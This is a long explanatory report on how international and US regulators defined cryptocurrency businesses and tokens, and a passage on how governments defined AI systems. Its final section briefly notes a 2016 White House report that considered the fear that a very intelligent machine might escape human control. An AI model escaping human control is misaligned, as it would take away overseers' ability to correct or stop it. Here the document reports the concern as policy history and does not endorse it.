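Liberty Reserve had more than a million users, most of them outside the United States, so one country's rules had limited reach. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, coordinates such rules across countries. It has about forty members and writes the Recommendations, the international standard against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to this standard, most through regional bodies.

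FATF began by defining terms. Australia, Canada, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States drafted a paper for its February 2014 meetings, ten delegations sent comments, and the members adopted it that June. FATF's *Virtual Currencies* (2014) calls a common set of terms "a crucial first step" and warns that the terms might change. An earlier description had already become outdated. In October 2012 the European Central Bank described virtual currency as unregulated money that its developers issue and usually control, but nobody controlled bitcoin in that way, and by 2014 several countries had begun to regulate virtual currencies.

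The paper separated currencies that people could exchange for ordinary money from those they could not, such as the gold in the online game World of Warcraft. FATF cared mainly about the first kind, since a launderer has to get value out again. (Several websites did trade World of Warcraft gold on a black market, and FATF accepted that a currency could change category if such a market grew.)

In its *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Currencies* (2015), FATF told countries to concentrate on "nodes", the points where virtual currency meets the regulated financial system. In practice this meant exchangers. FATF advised against regulating people who only bought things with virtual currency, and postponed the question of person-to-person transfers.

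The guidance was not binding, and some countries did nothing. In July 2018 finance ministers of the G20, the group of the largest economies, asked FATF to clarify by October how its standards applied to cryptocurrency. FATF met the deadline, helped by four years of earlier work. *Financial Action Task Force Defines Virtual Assets and Calls for Further Regulation*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports that the new definition of a "virtual asset" covered "digital representations of value" that people can trade or transfer digitally and use for payment or investment. FATF also defined a "virtual asset service provider" and required countries to license or register every such provider.

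FATF set out the details in an Interpretive Note adopted on 21 June 2019. Each provider needs a licence or registration at least in the place where it was created. It must check the identity of an occasional customer whose transaction exceeds 1,000 dollars or euros, while the general threshold for financial firms is 15,000. Countries may ban virtual assets instead. FATF's *Public Statement on Virtual Assets and Related Providers* (2019) adds that countries may not leave supervision to a self-regulatory body. By contrast, the biologists at Asilomar and Britain's Internet providers had both relied on some form of self-regulation.

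### Who counts as a provider

A person or company is a provider if it does at least one of five things, as a business and on behalf of somebody else:

1. exchanging virtual assets for government-issued money
2. exchanging one virtual asset for another
3. transferring virtual assets
4. keeping or administering virtual assets, or the instruments that give control of them
5. taking part in, or providing financial services for, an issuer's offer or sale of a virtual asset

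Suppose a woman in Lisbon buys 2,000 euros' worth of bitcoin from an online exchange. The exchange is a provider under the first activity because it sells bitcoin for euros, and also under the fourth if it keeps the coins for her. It must verify her identity, check her against sanctions lists, keep records and report anything suspicious.

She then moves the coins to a storage firm, which holds the private key for her and never buys or sells anything. The firm is still a provider under the fourth activity, because whoever holds the key can spend the coins. Since the exchange and the storage firm are both providers, the "Travel Rule" applies, and the exchange must immediately and securely send the storage firm identifying information about the sender and the recipient. The two firms can use a separate channel, since the names don't have to be on the blockchain. Banks already sent similar information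 with wire transfers.

Suppose a cryptocurrency owner installs a self-hosted wallet app, which creates a new key and stores it only on her phone, and moves her coins there. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) calls this an "unhosted" wallet. She is acting for herself, so she is not a virtual asset service provider under FATF's standards. The app's developer never holds her key, and FATF does not apply its standards to software. If she pays a neighbour who also has a self-hosted wallet, no firm has to check or report the payment.

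FATF (2026), in its seventh update on virtual assets, found that 58 of the 66 governments that had rated the risk from payments like this called it high. But only 31 of 133 governments collected figures on how common such payments were.

Wallets are harder to classify when several people hold keys to them and a firm holds only one key. Coin Center, an American group that defends cryptocurrency users, found FATF's 2021 guidance on such wallets vague and inconsistent, according to *FATF's updated guidance on virtual assets and DeFi*, a page from a company that sells compliance software. The guidance did appear to exclude firms whose customers could always move their money on their own.

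### Why the firm was easier to define than the coin

The same bitcoin can be used as savings, a payment or a ransom. To classify the coin, regulators would have had to decide which use mattered, and that decision would have determined which agency was in charge. Whether a token is a security, for example, is still disputed. FinCEN avoided this problem by looking at what the firm did. Of its three categories, only the one based on moving value for other people fit, because the other two depended on what bitcoin was.

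FATF similarly told countries in its draft Interpretive Note to treat virtual assets as "property", "proceeds", "funds" or other "corresponding value", so prosecutors could use whichever term their national law already contained. The definition of a provider excludes anyone the Recommendations already cover, but a stockbroker who sells a token that counts as a security has similar duties under those older rules. The token's legal classification therefore rarely affects whether someone has to check the customer.

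Banking law also supplied the other parts of the definition. Money laundering was already a crime, the limits for customer checks needed only a new number, and governments had long held firms responsible for knowing whose money they handled. FATF left out everything its members might have disagreed on more. Larson notes in *FATF updates standards to prevent misuse of virtual assets* that FATF stressed in 2018 that its rules implied no protection for consumers or investors.

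The drawback of regulating intermediaries is that the rules don't cover transactions made without one. This was a small problem in 2015, because most people got bitcoin through an exchange.

### Mutual evaluation and the grey list

FATF relies on mutual evaluation, in which countries assess one another, because it cannot fine a government. The country under review sends its laws and statistics to a team of lawyers, financial supervisors and police from other countries. The team compares them with each of the forty Recommendations and rates the country on each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Virtual assets come under Recommendation 15, which has nine criteria for them, covering areas such as licensing, supervision and sanctions.

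The assessors then visit, usually for about two weeks, and interview officials and firms to judge whether the laws work in practice. They write a draft, the government disputes any findings it thinks are unfair, and the members debate the report at a plenary meeting before publishing it. The country later reports back on the weaknesses and can ask for a better rating once it has fixed them. Nine regional bodies evaluate the countries that are not FATF members.

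A country with poor results overall goes to a review group and normally has a year to improve. If it does too little, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", called the grey list. The government then reports regularly on its progress. When it has finished the plan, assessors visit to check, and the members decide whether to remove the country from the list. FATF puts the most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a black list and asks its members to take extra precautions or countermeasures.

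FATF's procedure can put pressure on a government without quickly producing rules, as happened in Vietnam. Assessors rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 15 in 2022. FATF put it on the grey list in June 2023 with an action plan that included regulating virtual assets. In FATF's 2026 survey, Vietnam still reported that it had not decided on an approach and had no licensing law in force. A bad rating on Recommendation 15 alone does not lead to listing, so a government with better results elsewhere has even less reason to hurry.

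### The text and its use

FinCEN's guidance of March 2013 is a reasonable choice for the first alarm, although the European Central Bank had written about virtual currencies five months earlier. FATF issued the first common text on who must act in June 2015, 27 months after the alarm, and adopted the binding definition in October 2018, 67 months after it. Common use began in 2020, about seven years after the alarm, when assessors first rated countries against the new text.

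FATF has since counted how many governments have got how far:

| By mid-2026, governments that | Number |
|---|---|
| Belonged to FATF's global network | 205 |
| Answered its survey | 147 |
| Had assessed the laundering risks of virtual assets | 124 |
| Required providers to obtain a licence or register | 95 |
| Had passed a Travel Rule law | 91 |
| Had licensed or registered at least one provider | 76 |
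| Had taken any supervisory action over the Travel Rule | 36 |

Not all of the 205 jurisdictions should reach the bottom of the table, since 21 of those that answered ban virtual assets. But the gap between the 91 and the 36 is large. FATF suggests that many of the laws are recent and that supervisors may still be getting started or have cases under way. The delay matters more for this rule than for most because a provider that sends a customer's details needs a recipient that is ready to receive them, so an exchange in a strict country gains little from the rule when it deals with one in a country that never enforces it.

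The governments reported these figures themselves, and outside assessors were harsher. They found that 59 of 149 countries had satisfactory licensing rules, and that only 48 had properly assessed the risks and acted on the results. On Recommendation 15 as a whole, one country (the Bahamas) was fully compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. Nearly two-thirds were therefore partially compliant or non-compliant, down from 70 per cent in 2025. Some ratings are several years old and predate recent laws, so actual compliance probably lies between the two sets of figures.

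Countries can also comply with the same standard through opposite policies. The United States licenses exchanges and China bans them, and assessors rated both largely compliant in 2020. Among governments that answered the survey, the share reporting a full or partial ban rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2026. FATF permits bans, but governments that impose them still have to find and punish illegal exchanges, and FATF doubts that all of these governments can.

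### Decentralised finance and stablecoins

The dependence on intermediaries became a serious problem with decentralised finance, or DeFi, which runs on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out trades or loans automatically. Someone who swaps tokens this way deals with a program and may never deal with a company. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) reports that users had $86.6 billion deposited in such programs in May 2026, about 85 per cent more than three years earlier. That is still only about 4 to 6 per cent of the virtual asset market.

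FATF published draft guidance on DeFi in March 2021 and then, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, delayed the final version from June to October to consider industry comments. In the final text, FATF accepted that a program is not a provider, but held that people who keep "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi service may be. The industry wanted to know how much influence was sufficient. In its 2026 report, FATF lists signs to look for, such as holding a large share of the votes, being able to change the program's settings, and profiting from it, but leaves the criteria to each country.

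If the founders of a lending program keep a fifth of the votes and a key that can halt the program in an emergency, one regulator might reasonably call this sufficient influence and demand a licence, while another might treat the key as a safety feature. Both would be following FATF's text. People who hide behind pseudonyms plainly control other services. FATF's standards cover these services even when there is nobody to hold responsible, but FATF advises countries that cannot enforce the rules to treat them as unregulated.

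In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 governments had not identified any DeFi service in their territory that counted as a provider. Four required such services to obtain a licence, and two had issued one. Defenders of DeFi could read this as evidence that the services really are decentralised. FATF thinks many are not, and that regulators lack the expertise to see who is in charge. The survey cannot settle the argument because it does not distinguish regulators that looked and found nothing from those that have not looked.

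FATF advises working on the "choke points" around services that nobody controls, according to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules*. These include exchanges where people cash out, operators of the websites people use to reach the services, and stablecoin issuers.

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its price fixed, usually at one dollar. The issuer closely resembles the administrator in FinCEN's 2013 guidance and is fairly easy to find. The dispute is over how much the issuer should do after selling the token. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF targeted report on stablecoins and unhosted wallets* (2026) explains that criminals increasingly pass stablecoins directly between self-hosted wallets because the tokens keep their value and are easy to sell. Some issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet, and FATF would like more issuers to be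 able to do so. People who value self-hosted wallets compare them to cash, which also changes hands without a bank's permission. CMS's *FATF* (2026) notes that FATF's standards require no rules for stablecoins beyond those for providers, and that few countries have written any.

Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, shows the limits of freezing stablecoins. US authorities found that it had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, much of it from online fraud. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Freezing is useful against laundering only if the issuer answers to a government that wants it to freeze funds.

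### Who wrote the standard

Poorer countries have had to adopt rules that they did little to shape. None of the five countries that drafted the 2014 vocabulary was poor. The G20 asked for a binding text, and FATF's members adopted it three months later. Most of the 205 jurisdictions in the network could influence the text only through their regional bodies, yet all face evaluation and possible listing. Critics say that poorer governments pass laws to stay off the grey list, whether or not cryptocurrency is a pressing problem for them, and assign officials they can hardly spare to the work. The survey results are fairly consistent with this complaint. FATF reports that countries with less capacity struggle most with Recommendation 15, and 58 jurisdictions did not answer the survey.

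FATF mainly replies that virtual assets cross borders, so a gap in one country harms people in others. Huione is a strong example because its customers' victims lived all over the world. The argument justifies applying the standard widely, but not having so few countries write it.

FATF has also tried to lighten the burden. In its Recommendations, FATF (2012) accepts that countries "cannot all take identical measures" and should adapt the standard to their circumstances. Under listing rules it changed in October 2024, it does not normally review the least developed countries for the grey list unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives them two years to improve instead of one. Since February 2025 it has required countries to allow simpler checks where the risk is low. It also offers training and has begun to invite a few non-members to its meetings as guests, with Senegal among the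 first.

Most of these changes affect how FATF applies the standard, and only the guest seats relate to who writes it. FATF's members and 31 other jurisdictions account for about 97 per cent of the world's virtual asset market. The 31 include Nigeria, Pakistan and Vietnam, which still take part in FATF's decisions mainly through their regional bodies.

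## Cryptocurrency and investor protection since 2014

Regulators never had to decide what a coin was to write money-laundering rules, but American investor protection depends on whether somebody has sold a "security", a legal category that includes shares, bonds and, as courts have interpreted it, some much less conventional things. A company that sells securities to the public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish its accounts and risks, unless it qualifies for an exemption. A platform where people trade securities must register too. Regulators agreed early that buyers of cryptocurrency could lose money to fraud or to sellers who hid information, but they disagreed about which coins the securities laws covered, and US agencies took almost twelve years to publish a common answer.

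### One asset, several legal names

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, announced in March 2014 that it would treat virtual currency as property. Spending bitcoin therefore counts as selling property, and the spender may owe tax on any gain. For example, someone who buys a four-dollar coffee with bitcoin that cost one dollar has a gain of three dollars.

In September 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, took action against Coinflip, a small San Francisco company that ran an unregistered market in bitcoin options. The agency found that bitcoin was a commodity, like wheat or oil, which gave it power over bitcoin derivatives. It could also pursue fraud and manipulation in the "spot" market, where people buy the coins themselves, but it could not license ordinary spot exchanges or set rules for them in advance.

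The SEC warned investors in May 2014 about fraud and theft in bitcoin investments. This section treats that warning as the first alarm, although the SEC had issued a narrower one about Ponzi schemes in July 2013. The SEC did not explain how securities law applied to the sale of a token until July 2017, in a report on a failed investment fund called The DAO.

The labels regulators apply to cryptocurrency conflict less than they seem to. A sack of wheat is both property and a commodity, because the tax office and the futures regulator classify it for different purposes. "Security" was the troublesome label because it determined whether the seller had to register, whether an exchange could lawfully list the token, and which agency was in charge.

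U.S. agencies have applied several different labels to XRP, a coin sold by the San Francisco company Ripple. In May 2015 the Treasury's FinCEN fined Ripple $700,000 for selling XRP without registering as a money services business. The IRS treated XRP as property throughout. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple for selling it as an unregistered security. In March 2026 the SEC listed it as a commodity.

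### The *Howey* test

In the 1940s the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to hotel guests from out of state. Most buyers also signed a contract under which the company tended the trees and paid them a share of the profits. In 1946 the US Supreme Court ruled that the company had sold "investment contracts", a kind of security that federal securities law lists but doesn't define. Courts have since found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and receipts for Scotch whisky.

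The test has three elements, according to SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), the joint interpretation that finally set out a common position. There must be an investment of money, in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profits derived from the efforts of others. All three are necessary. (Many lawyers count four by splitting the last one.)

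Suppose a start-up plans a network on which people can rent out spare disk space. It sells 20 million tokens at 50 cents each. It says it will use the $10 million to build the network within two years, and that demand for storage should then push up the price of the tokens. A nurse buys 2,000 tokens for $1,000.

1. *Investment of money.* She has paid $1,000. Paying in cryptocurrency would also count.
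2. *Common enterprise.* The start-up pools everyone's money in one project, so the buyers gain or lose together. The SEC had sometimes suggested that it did not have to prove this element, but in 2026 it accepted that it did.
3. *Profits from the efforts of others.* There is no network yet, and only the start-up is going to build it.

The start-up has sold an investment contract and must register the sale or find an exemption.

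A year later the nurse sells her tokens on an exchange for $1,600 to an electrician who has never dealt with the start-up. His money goes to her, not to the start-up. If the start-up is still building the network and publishing its progress, he is probably relying on its work much as she did. If the network is finished and runs by itself, he is more like someone who buys copper because he expects the price to rise. Most of the American argument has been about resales like this one. The judges in *Howey* did not have to decide whether reselling a strip of orange trees without the service contract would be a sale of securities. But an exchange needs to know whether the tokens it trades are securities, because if they are, it must register.

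The DAO, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that collected money to invest in projects, was an easier case because the SEC looked at the original sale. In April and May 2016 buyers paid about 12 million ether, Ethereum's own currency, then worth roughly $150 million, for tokens that carried votes and a share of any profits. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the ether. The SEC concluded that ether counted as money, that the buyers had pooled it and that they expected profits from other people's work. The last point was less obvious because the buyers were supposed to run the fund themselves by voting. But they could vote only on proposals approved by people the founders had chosen, and thousands of strangers using pseudonyms could hardly act together. The SEC brought no charges but warned other token sellers that *Howey* applied.

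### Ether, XRP and the courts

In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews share offerings, said in a speech that a token sold as a security could stop being one once its network was sufficiently decentralised, because buyers would no longer depend on any particular group's work. Setting aside the original fundraising, he did not regard sales of ether at the time as securities transactions. The market treated the speech as a ruling, but it was one official's opinion. In April 2019 SEC staff published a framework with dozens of factors to weigh, none of them decisive.

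The Ripple case also depended on whether token sales were investment contracts. The SEC alleged that Ripple had raised more than $1.3 billion from unregistered sales of XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, in New York, ruled that sales of about $729 million to institutions under written contracts were investment contracts, because those buyers knew they were funding Ripple and had heard its plans. She ruled that sales of about $757 million on exchanges were not, because the buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. Torres also found that XRP itself was not a contract or scheme.

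Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same court, rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose stablecoin had collapsed. Rakoff reasoned that a company's public promises reach people who buy on an exchange as well as those who buy directly. Torres's approach has the awkward result that ordinary members of the public get less protection than institutions with lawyers. But it is hard to call a purchase a contract with Ripple when the buyer doesn't know whether Ripple is the seller. An appeals court might have settled the matter, but Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in August 2025, leaving in place a $125 million penalty where the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion.

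In March 2023 two regulators classified ether differently. The CFTC described it as a commodity when it sued the exchange Binance, and New York's attorney general described it as a security when suing another exchange. In June the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange, alleging that it traded at least thirteen tokens that were securities, including Solana and Cardano.

### How the two agencies came together

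The SEC changed course when President Trump returned to office. On 21 January 2025 its acting chair, Mark Uyeda, set up a Crypto Task Force, which held public round tables and received more than 300 written submissions. The following month the SEC dropped the Coinbase case. In his speech *The Securities and Exchange Commission’s Approach to Digital Assets* (Atkins, 2025), Uyeda's successor, Paul Atkins, called the question of whether crypto assets are securities confounding, since "crypto asset" describes a technology and the securities laws do not define it.

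The task force belonged to the SEC alone, and Project Crypto did too at first. Atkins started this programme of rule changes in July 2025, after a presidential working group told the SEC and the CFTC to use their existing powers. The CFTC joined on 29 January 2026. On 11 March the agencies signed a memorandum of understanding, which Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* (2026) describes as a formal framework for harmonising their work. They issued the interpretation six days later.

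The interpretation is formally the SEC's, but the CFTC added guidance that it would apply its own statute consistently with it. This was the first common text, nearly 12 years after the SEC's warning of May 2014.

### The five categories

The interpretation sorts tokens by what they do:

| Category | What it covers | Example | A security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token that people need in order to use a working crypto network, and that takes its value from the network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
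| Digital collectible | Digital art, game items and "meme coins" that people buy for fun | CryptoPunks | No, but a part-share in one item may be |
| Digital tool | A ticket, membership or credential | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | A token whose designers mean it to hold a steady value | None named | Depends on the type |
| Digital security | An ordinary security, such as a share, that somebody records on a blockchain | None named | Yes |

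The document classifies eighteen tokens as digital commodities, sixteen in the main text and two, Algorand and LBRY Credits, in a footnote, though summaries of it disagree about the number. The SEC picked the sixteen because each already had a futures contract trading on a market that the CFTC supervises, and added the other two to show that a token can qualify without one. The document also lists five collectibles and two tools.

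The list seems inconsistent with the SEC's earlier lawsuits. It includes Solana, Cardano and LBRY Credits, although in November 2022 the SEC had persuaded a federal judge in New Hampshire that the company behind LBRY Credits had sold them as unregistered securities. The company later closed. The SEC can reconcile these positions because it now holds that a token may be a commodity even when a particular sale of it is an investment contract. According to Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026), the courts had held this all along.

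### Entering and leaving an investment contract

Under the interpretation, a token that is not itself a security becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer persuades people to invest money in a common enterprise by promising "essential managerial efforts" from which they could reasonably expect a profit. Clerical work and technical upkeep do not count as managerial efforts.

Several things affect whether a buyer's expectation of profit is reasonable. The promise has to come from the issuer or somebody it has authorised, so social media posts by an unconnected person cannot create an investment contract. It has to reach the buyer before or during the sale, and it should be specific. A plan with milestones, named staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit would probably be enough, but a vague hope with no business plan would probably not.

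The last condition of the SEC's test gives some issuers a reason not to describe their plans in detail, even though the SEC encourages them to do so. The storage start-up, which published a budget and a timetable, takes on all the duties of a seller of securities. A rival that posts a cartoon and hints at big plans may take on none. In that case, its buyers also lose the SEC's protection against fraud, although the CFTC might still step in.

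Giving tokens away does not create an investment contract, because nobody has invested any money. This applies to many "airdrops", in which an issuer sends free tokens to selected people. The interpretation covers a surprise gift of tokens to volunteers who have tried a test version of a start-up's network, but not a reward announced during the test to attract volunteers, because those volunteers have given their work in exchange.

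A token leaves an investment contract when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer's promises to remain attached to it. The SEC describes two ways this can happen. The first is that the issuer keeps its promises, judged by what it said it would do. If it promised to make the network "decentralised", for instance, its own definition of that word applies. The second is that the issuer fails to keep its promises, either by announcing widely and unambiguously that it has given up or by doing nothing for so long that nobody expects anything more.

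If the start-up has finished the network and said so, the electrician has bought a commodity. If it is still building, the investment contract has passed to him with the tokens, and the sale must be registered or exempt. If it has publicly given up, he has also bought a commodity, even though that is when the tokens are most likely to be worthless. The start-up can still be liable to the nurse for failing to register or for misleading her, even after the tokens are no longer subject to the investment contract.

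### What the interpretation left open

Only the Supreme Court or Congress can replace the *Howey* test, so a judge may disagree with the SEC's entire classification of tokens. The SEC accepted that some tokens will fit none of its five categories and others will fit more than one. For example, it lists Fan Tokens, which sports clubs issue to supporters, as collectibles, but they could also be tools.

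It also left some doubt about what counts as control. A digital commodity has to belong to a "functional" network, meaning one on which people can use the token. The SEC reasons that such a network has no central party overseeing participation or handing out rewards. It defines a central party as someone with operational, economic or voting control, but doesn't say what percentage amounts to control. The Financial Action Task Force left its members with much the same problem when it wrote of "sufficient influence" over decentralised finance.

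The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, partly settles whether stablecoins are securities. It states that a "payment stablecoin" from a permitted issuer is not a security. The issuer must be a bank subsidiary or a federally or state-approved company, must generally redeem the coins for a fixed amount of money, and may not pay interest for holding them. Congress thus defined the exempt coin partly by who issues it. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026) reports that the SEC's fact sheet listed stablecoins among the assets that are "not securities". Under the full SEC text, however, stablecoins outside the Act may be securities, depending on the facts.

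The interpretation did not change tax law, the money-laundering rules or either agency's legal powers. The tax office still treats XRP as property. After eighteen tokens were officially classified as digital commodities, the CFTC still had no general authority to license the exchanges where people buy them.

### The CLARITY Act and what followed

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would have given the CFTC that authority and written the division of labour between the agencies into law. The House of Representatives passed it by 294 to 134 in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to begin debating it, eleven votes short of the 60 needed. CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) notes that the motion also missed a simple majority in a chamber with 53 Republicans, though the bill technically remains on the Senate's calendar. Democrats and a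 handful of Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

On 18 August, before the vote, the SEC proposed rules called Regulation Crypto Assets. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes two exemptions from registration, one for sales of up to $5 million over four years and one for sales of up to $75 million. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) specifies that the $75 million limit is yearly. The storage start-up's $10 million sale would be too large for the first exemption but could use the second if it met the conditions, including financial statements and regular reports. Rules against fraud would apply under both exemptions.

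The proposal would also make it easier for exchanges to tell when a token has left an investment contract, because an issuer could file a form certifying that it had completed its promised work or permanently stopped. But the proposal would not define "investment contract", as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, so the *Howey* test would still determine when one begins. Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) adds that the proposal does not cover custody, exchange trading or intermediaries for tokens that are securities. Public comments closed on 20 October, and SEC staff were still meeting commenters in early November.

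The CFTC has looked for authority in older statutes. It already regulates retail commodity trades made with borrowed money, unless the seller actually delivers the goods within 28 days, as Katten's *CFTC Launches Listed Spot Crypto Trading Initiative* explains. Since the Senate vote, the agency has relied on a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, to claim what Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* calls "a form of authority" over spot markets. State regulators will probably examine that reading closely. In November the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, said that exchanges already registered for derivatives might add spot trading, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026). The agency is taking comments until 14 December.

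A change of leadership could undo much of this, some of it quickly. The SEC issued the March interpretation without first asking for public comment, which the law does not require for interpretations, and a later commission could withdraw it the same way. The agencies' memorandum will matter only as long as both chairs want it to. If the SEC adopts Regulation Crypto Assets, a successor would need a new round of formal rulemaking to repeal it, which usually takes a year or more and invites lawsuits. Only Congress could reverse the stablecoin exclusion. Atkins made the same point when he asked for legislation, warning in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets* that the work could be "unwound by a future rogue regulator". A critic could reply that the same thing happened in 2025, when a new chair reversed an inherited policy.

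### The European Union's single law

The European Union wrote new categories into one statute, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). The European Commission proposed it in September 2020, and it became law in May 2023. Its rules on stablecoins applied from 30 June 2024 and the rest from 30 December 2024, with up to eighteen more months for firms already in business.

MiCA has three main categories of token. An e-money token tracks one official currency, such as the euro. An asset-referenced token tracks something else, such as gold or a basket of currencies. Any other token the law covers is an ordinary crypto-asset, which would include bitcoin. A company that offers tokens to the public generally has to publish a "white paper" describing the project and its risks. Custodians, exchanges and brokers need a licence from one member state, which is then valid in all of them. Buyers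 therefore get some protection whichever category a token falls into.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) made the boundary between financial instruments and other crypto-assets less important but did not remove it. MiCA does not cover tokens that count as financial instruments under older EU law, which member states had implemented differently, so the same token could be a financial instrument in one country and a crypto-asset under MiCA in another. The European Securities and Markets Authority published guidelines on classifying tokens in December 2024. MiCA also excludes unique tokens, though it may cover a large series of nearly identical ones. It excludes services provided in a "fully decentralised manner" but does not define the phrase.

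E-money tokens caused a sharper dispute. They are crypto-assets under MiCA and also money under EU payments law, so a firm that moved them for customers might have needed both a MiCA licence and a payments licence for the same service. In June 2025 the European Banking Authority advised national regulators not to insist on the payments licence until March 2026. Regulators have also disagreed about how strictly to grant MiCA licences. In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian authorities complained that countries were applying MiCA differently and asked for a single European supervisor for the largest firms.

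The European Banking Authority first warned consumers about virtual currencies in December 2013. The EU agreed on a common text 113 months later and began using it 13 months after that. The American agencies took 142 months to reach theirs. That difference in speed is fairly small, given how arbitrary the starting dates are. The results differ much more, since the EU has a binding law that covers exchanges, while the United States has an interpretation that does not cover them.

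### Whether the American delay did harm

Law firms that advise the crypto industry mostly think unclear rules caused harm. Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Issues Landmark Interpretation Classifying Crypto Assets Under Federal Securities Laws* (2026) complains that firms had to work out the rules from enforcement actions. Dechert (2026) argues that uncertainty pushed some issuers offshore, which left American investors with fewer options and less protection. The agencies also expect clearer rules to cut legal costs and bring some activity back to the United States, but they don't estimate the size of either effect. The law firms have clients who gain from lighter rules, and some companies that complained of unclear law were not trying to obey it.

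The opposite view is that the law was clear enough and that lawsuits worked. In testimony to a Senate panel titled *Demolition by Design*, Stark (2026), a former head of the SEC's internet enforcement office, accuses the agency under Atkins of abandoning investor protection in the name of innovation. The best evidence for enforcement is probably the case against Telegram, the messaging company, which raised $1.7 billion in 2018 from buyers of a planned coin. The SEC sued before Telegram delivered the coin, relying on *Howey* rather than a new category of token. A judge blocked the delivery in March 2020, and the company agreed to return more than $1.2 billion.

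But enforcement often came too late. Terraform's coins lost about $40 billion in value in May 2022, and the SEC sued nine months later. The exchange FTX, based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. It had secretly lent their deposits to a trading firm that its founder also owned. A rule that kept customers' money separate, with somebody checking, would have helped them much more than deciding which of the tokens on FTX were securities. LedgerX, a small American derivatives exchange that FTX owned, had to hold customers' money separately under the CFTC's supervision, and it stayed solvent. FTX's Japanese subsidiary, which Japan's financial regulator licensed under similar rules, also stayed solvent, and its customers could withdraw their money again within about three months.

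This suggests that the lack of a regulator for spot exchanges did more harm during the American delay than the long argument over what a token is. Spot exchanges still had no such regulator in December 2026. An American who buys bitcoin on one relies mainly on state licensing laws, many of them written for companies that wire money.

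## Artificial intelligence, 2016 to mid-2026

Governments addressing artificial intelligence (AI) began by agreeing on what the technology was, unlike the regulators of cryptocurrency. OECD members had a common definition of an AI system by May 2019, and the European Union, the Council of Europe and a United Nations panel have since adopted most of its wording. But in mid-2026 governments still disagreed about which harms to regulate, how much harm should trigger a rule, and who should be responsible for it.

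Two White House reports from 2016 make a reasonable starting point. In May, officials warned that the software which helps lenders, employers, universities and police forces make decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it to. In October, a second report considered the fear that a very intelligent machine might escape human control, and concluded that this should have little influence on current policy. The first alarm about discrimination therefore dates from May 2016. For catastrophe, May 2023 is a better date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. (Some scientists had given such warnings for years, but mostly in books and the press.)

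### What counts as an AI system

OECD governments began work on a definition in 2018. The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) states that no clear line separates AI from other software. Programs that read printed text, for example, use textbook AI methods, but most people no longer think of them as AI. The governments therefore defined an "AI system", a particular product that an official can inspect, and left AI itself undefined.

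The OECD adopted the definition on 22 May 2019, 36 months after the White House warning. It had five elements. An AI system was a machine, and people gave it objectives. It produced predictions, recommendations or decisions, and these affected its surroundings, either in the physical world or inside a computer. Systems could also differ in how much they did without human help. In November 2023 the OECD changed every element but the machine:

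| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers do not write down every objective |
| "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Data, rules and users' requests all shape what a system produces |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | Text, pictures and video plainly count |
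| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Adds "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on learning while people use them |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because people do not always program an AI system's objectives explicitly, not because it thought machines had begun to choose their own goals. A self-driving car may contain a rule about stopping at red lights but none about protecting lives, which is the rule's purpose. Nobody programmed ChatGPT's objectives directly either. It acquired them partly by imitating text that people had written and partly from training in which people judged its answers. A company could have argued that the 2019 wording did not cover such a chatbot, the product governments most wanted to cover.

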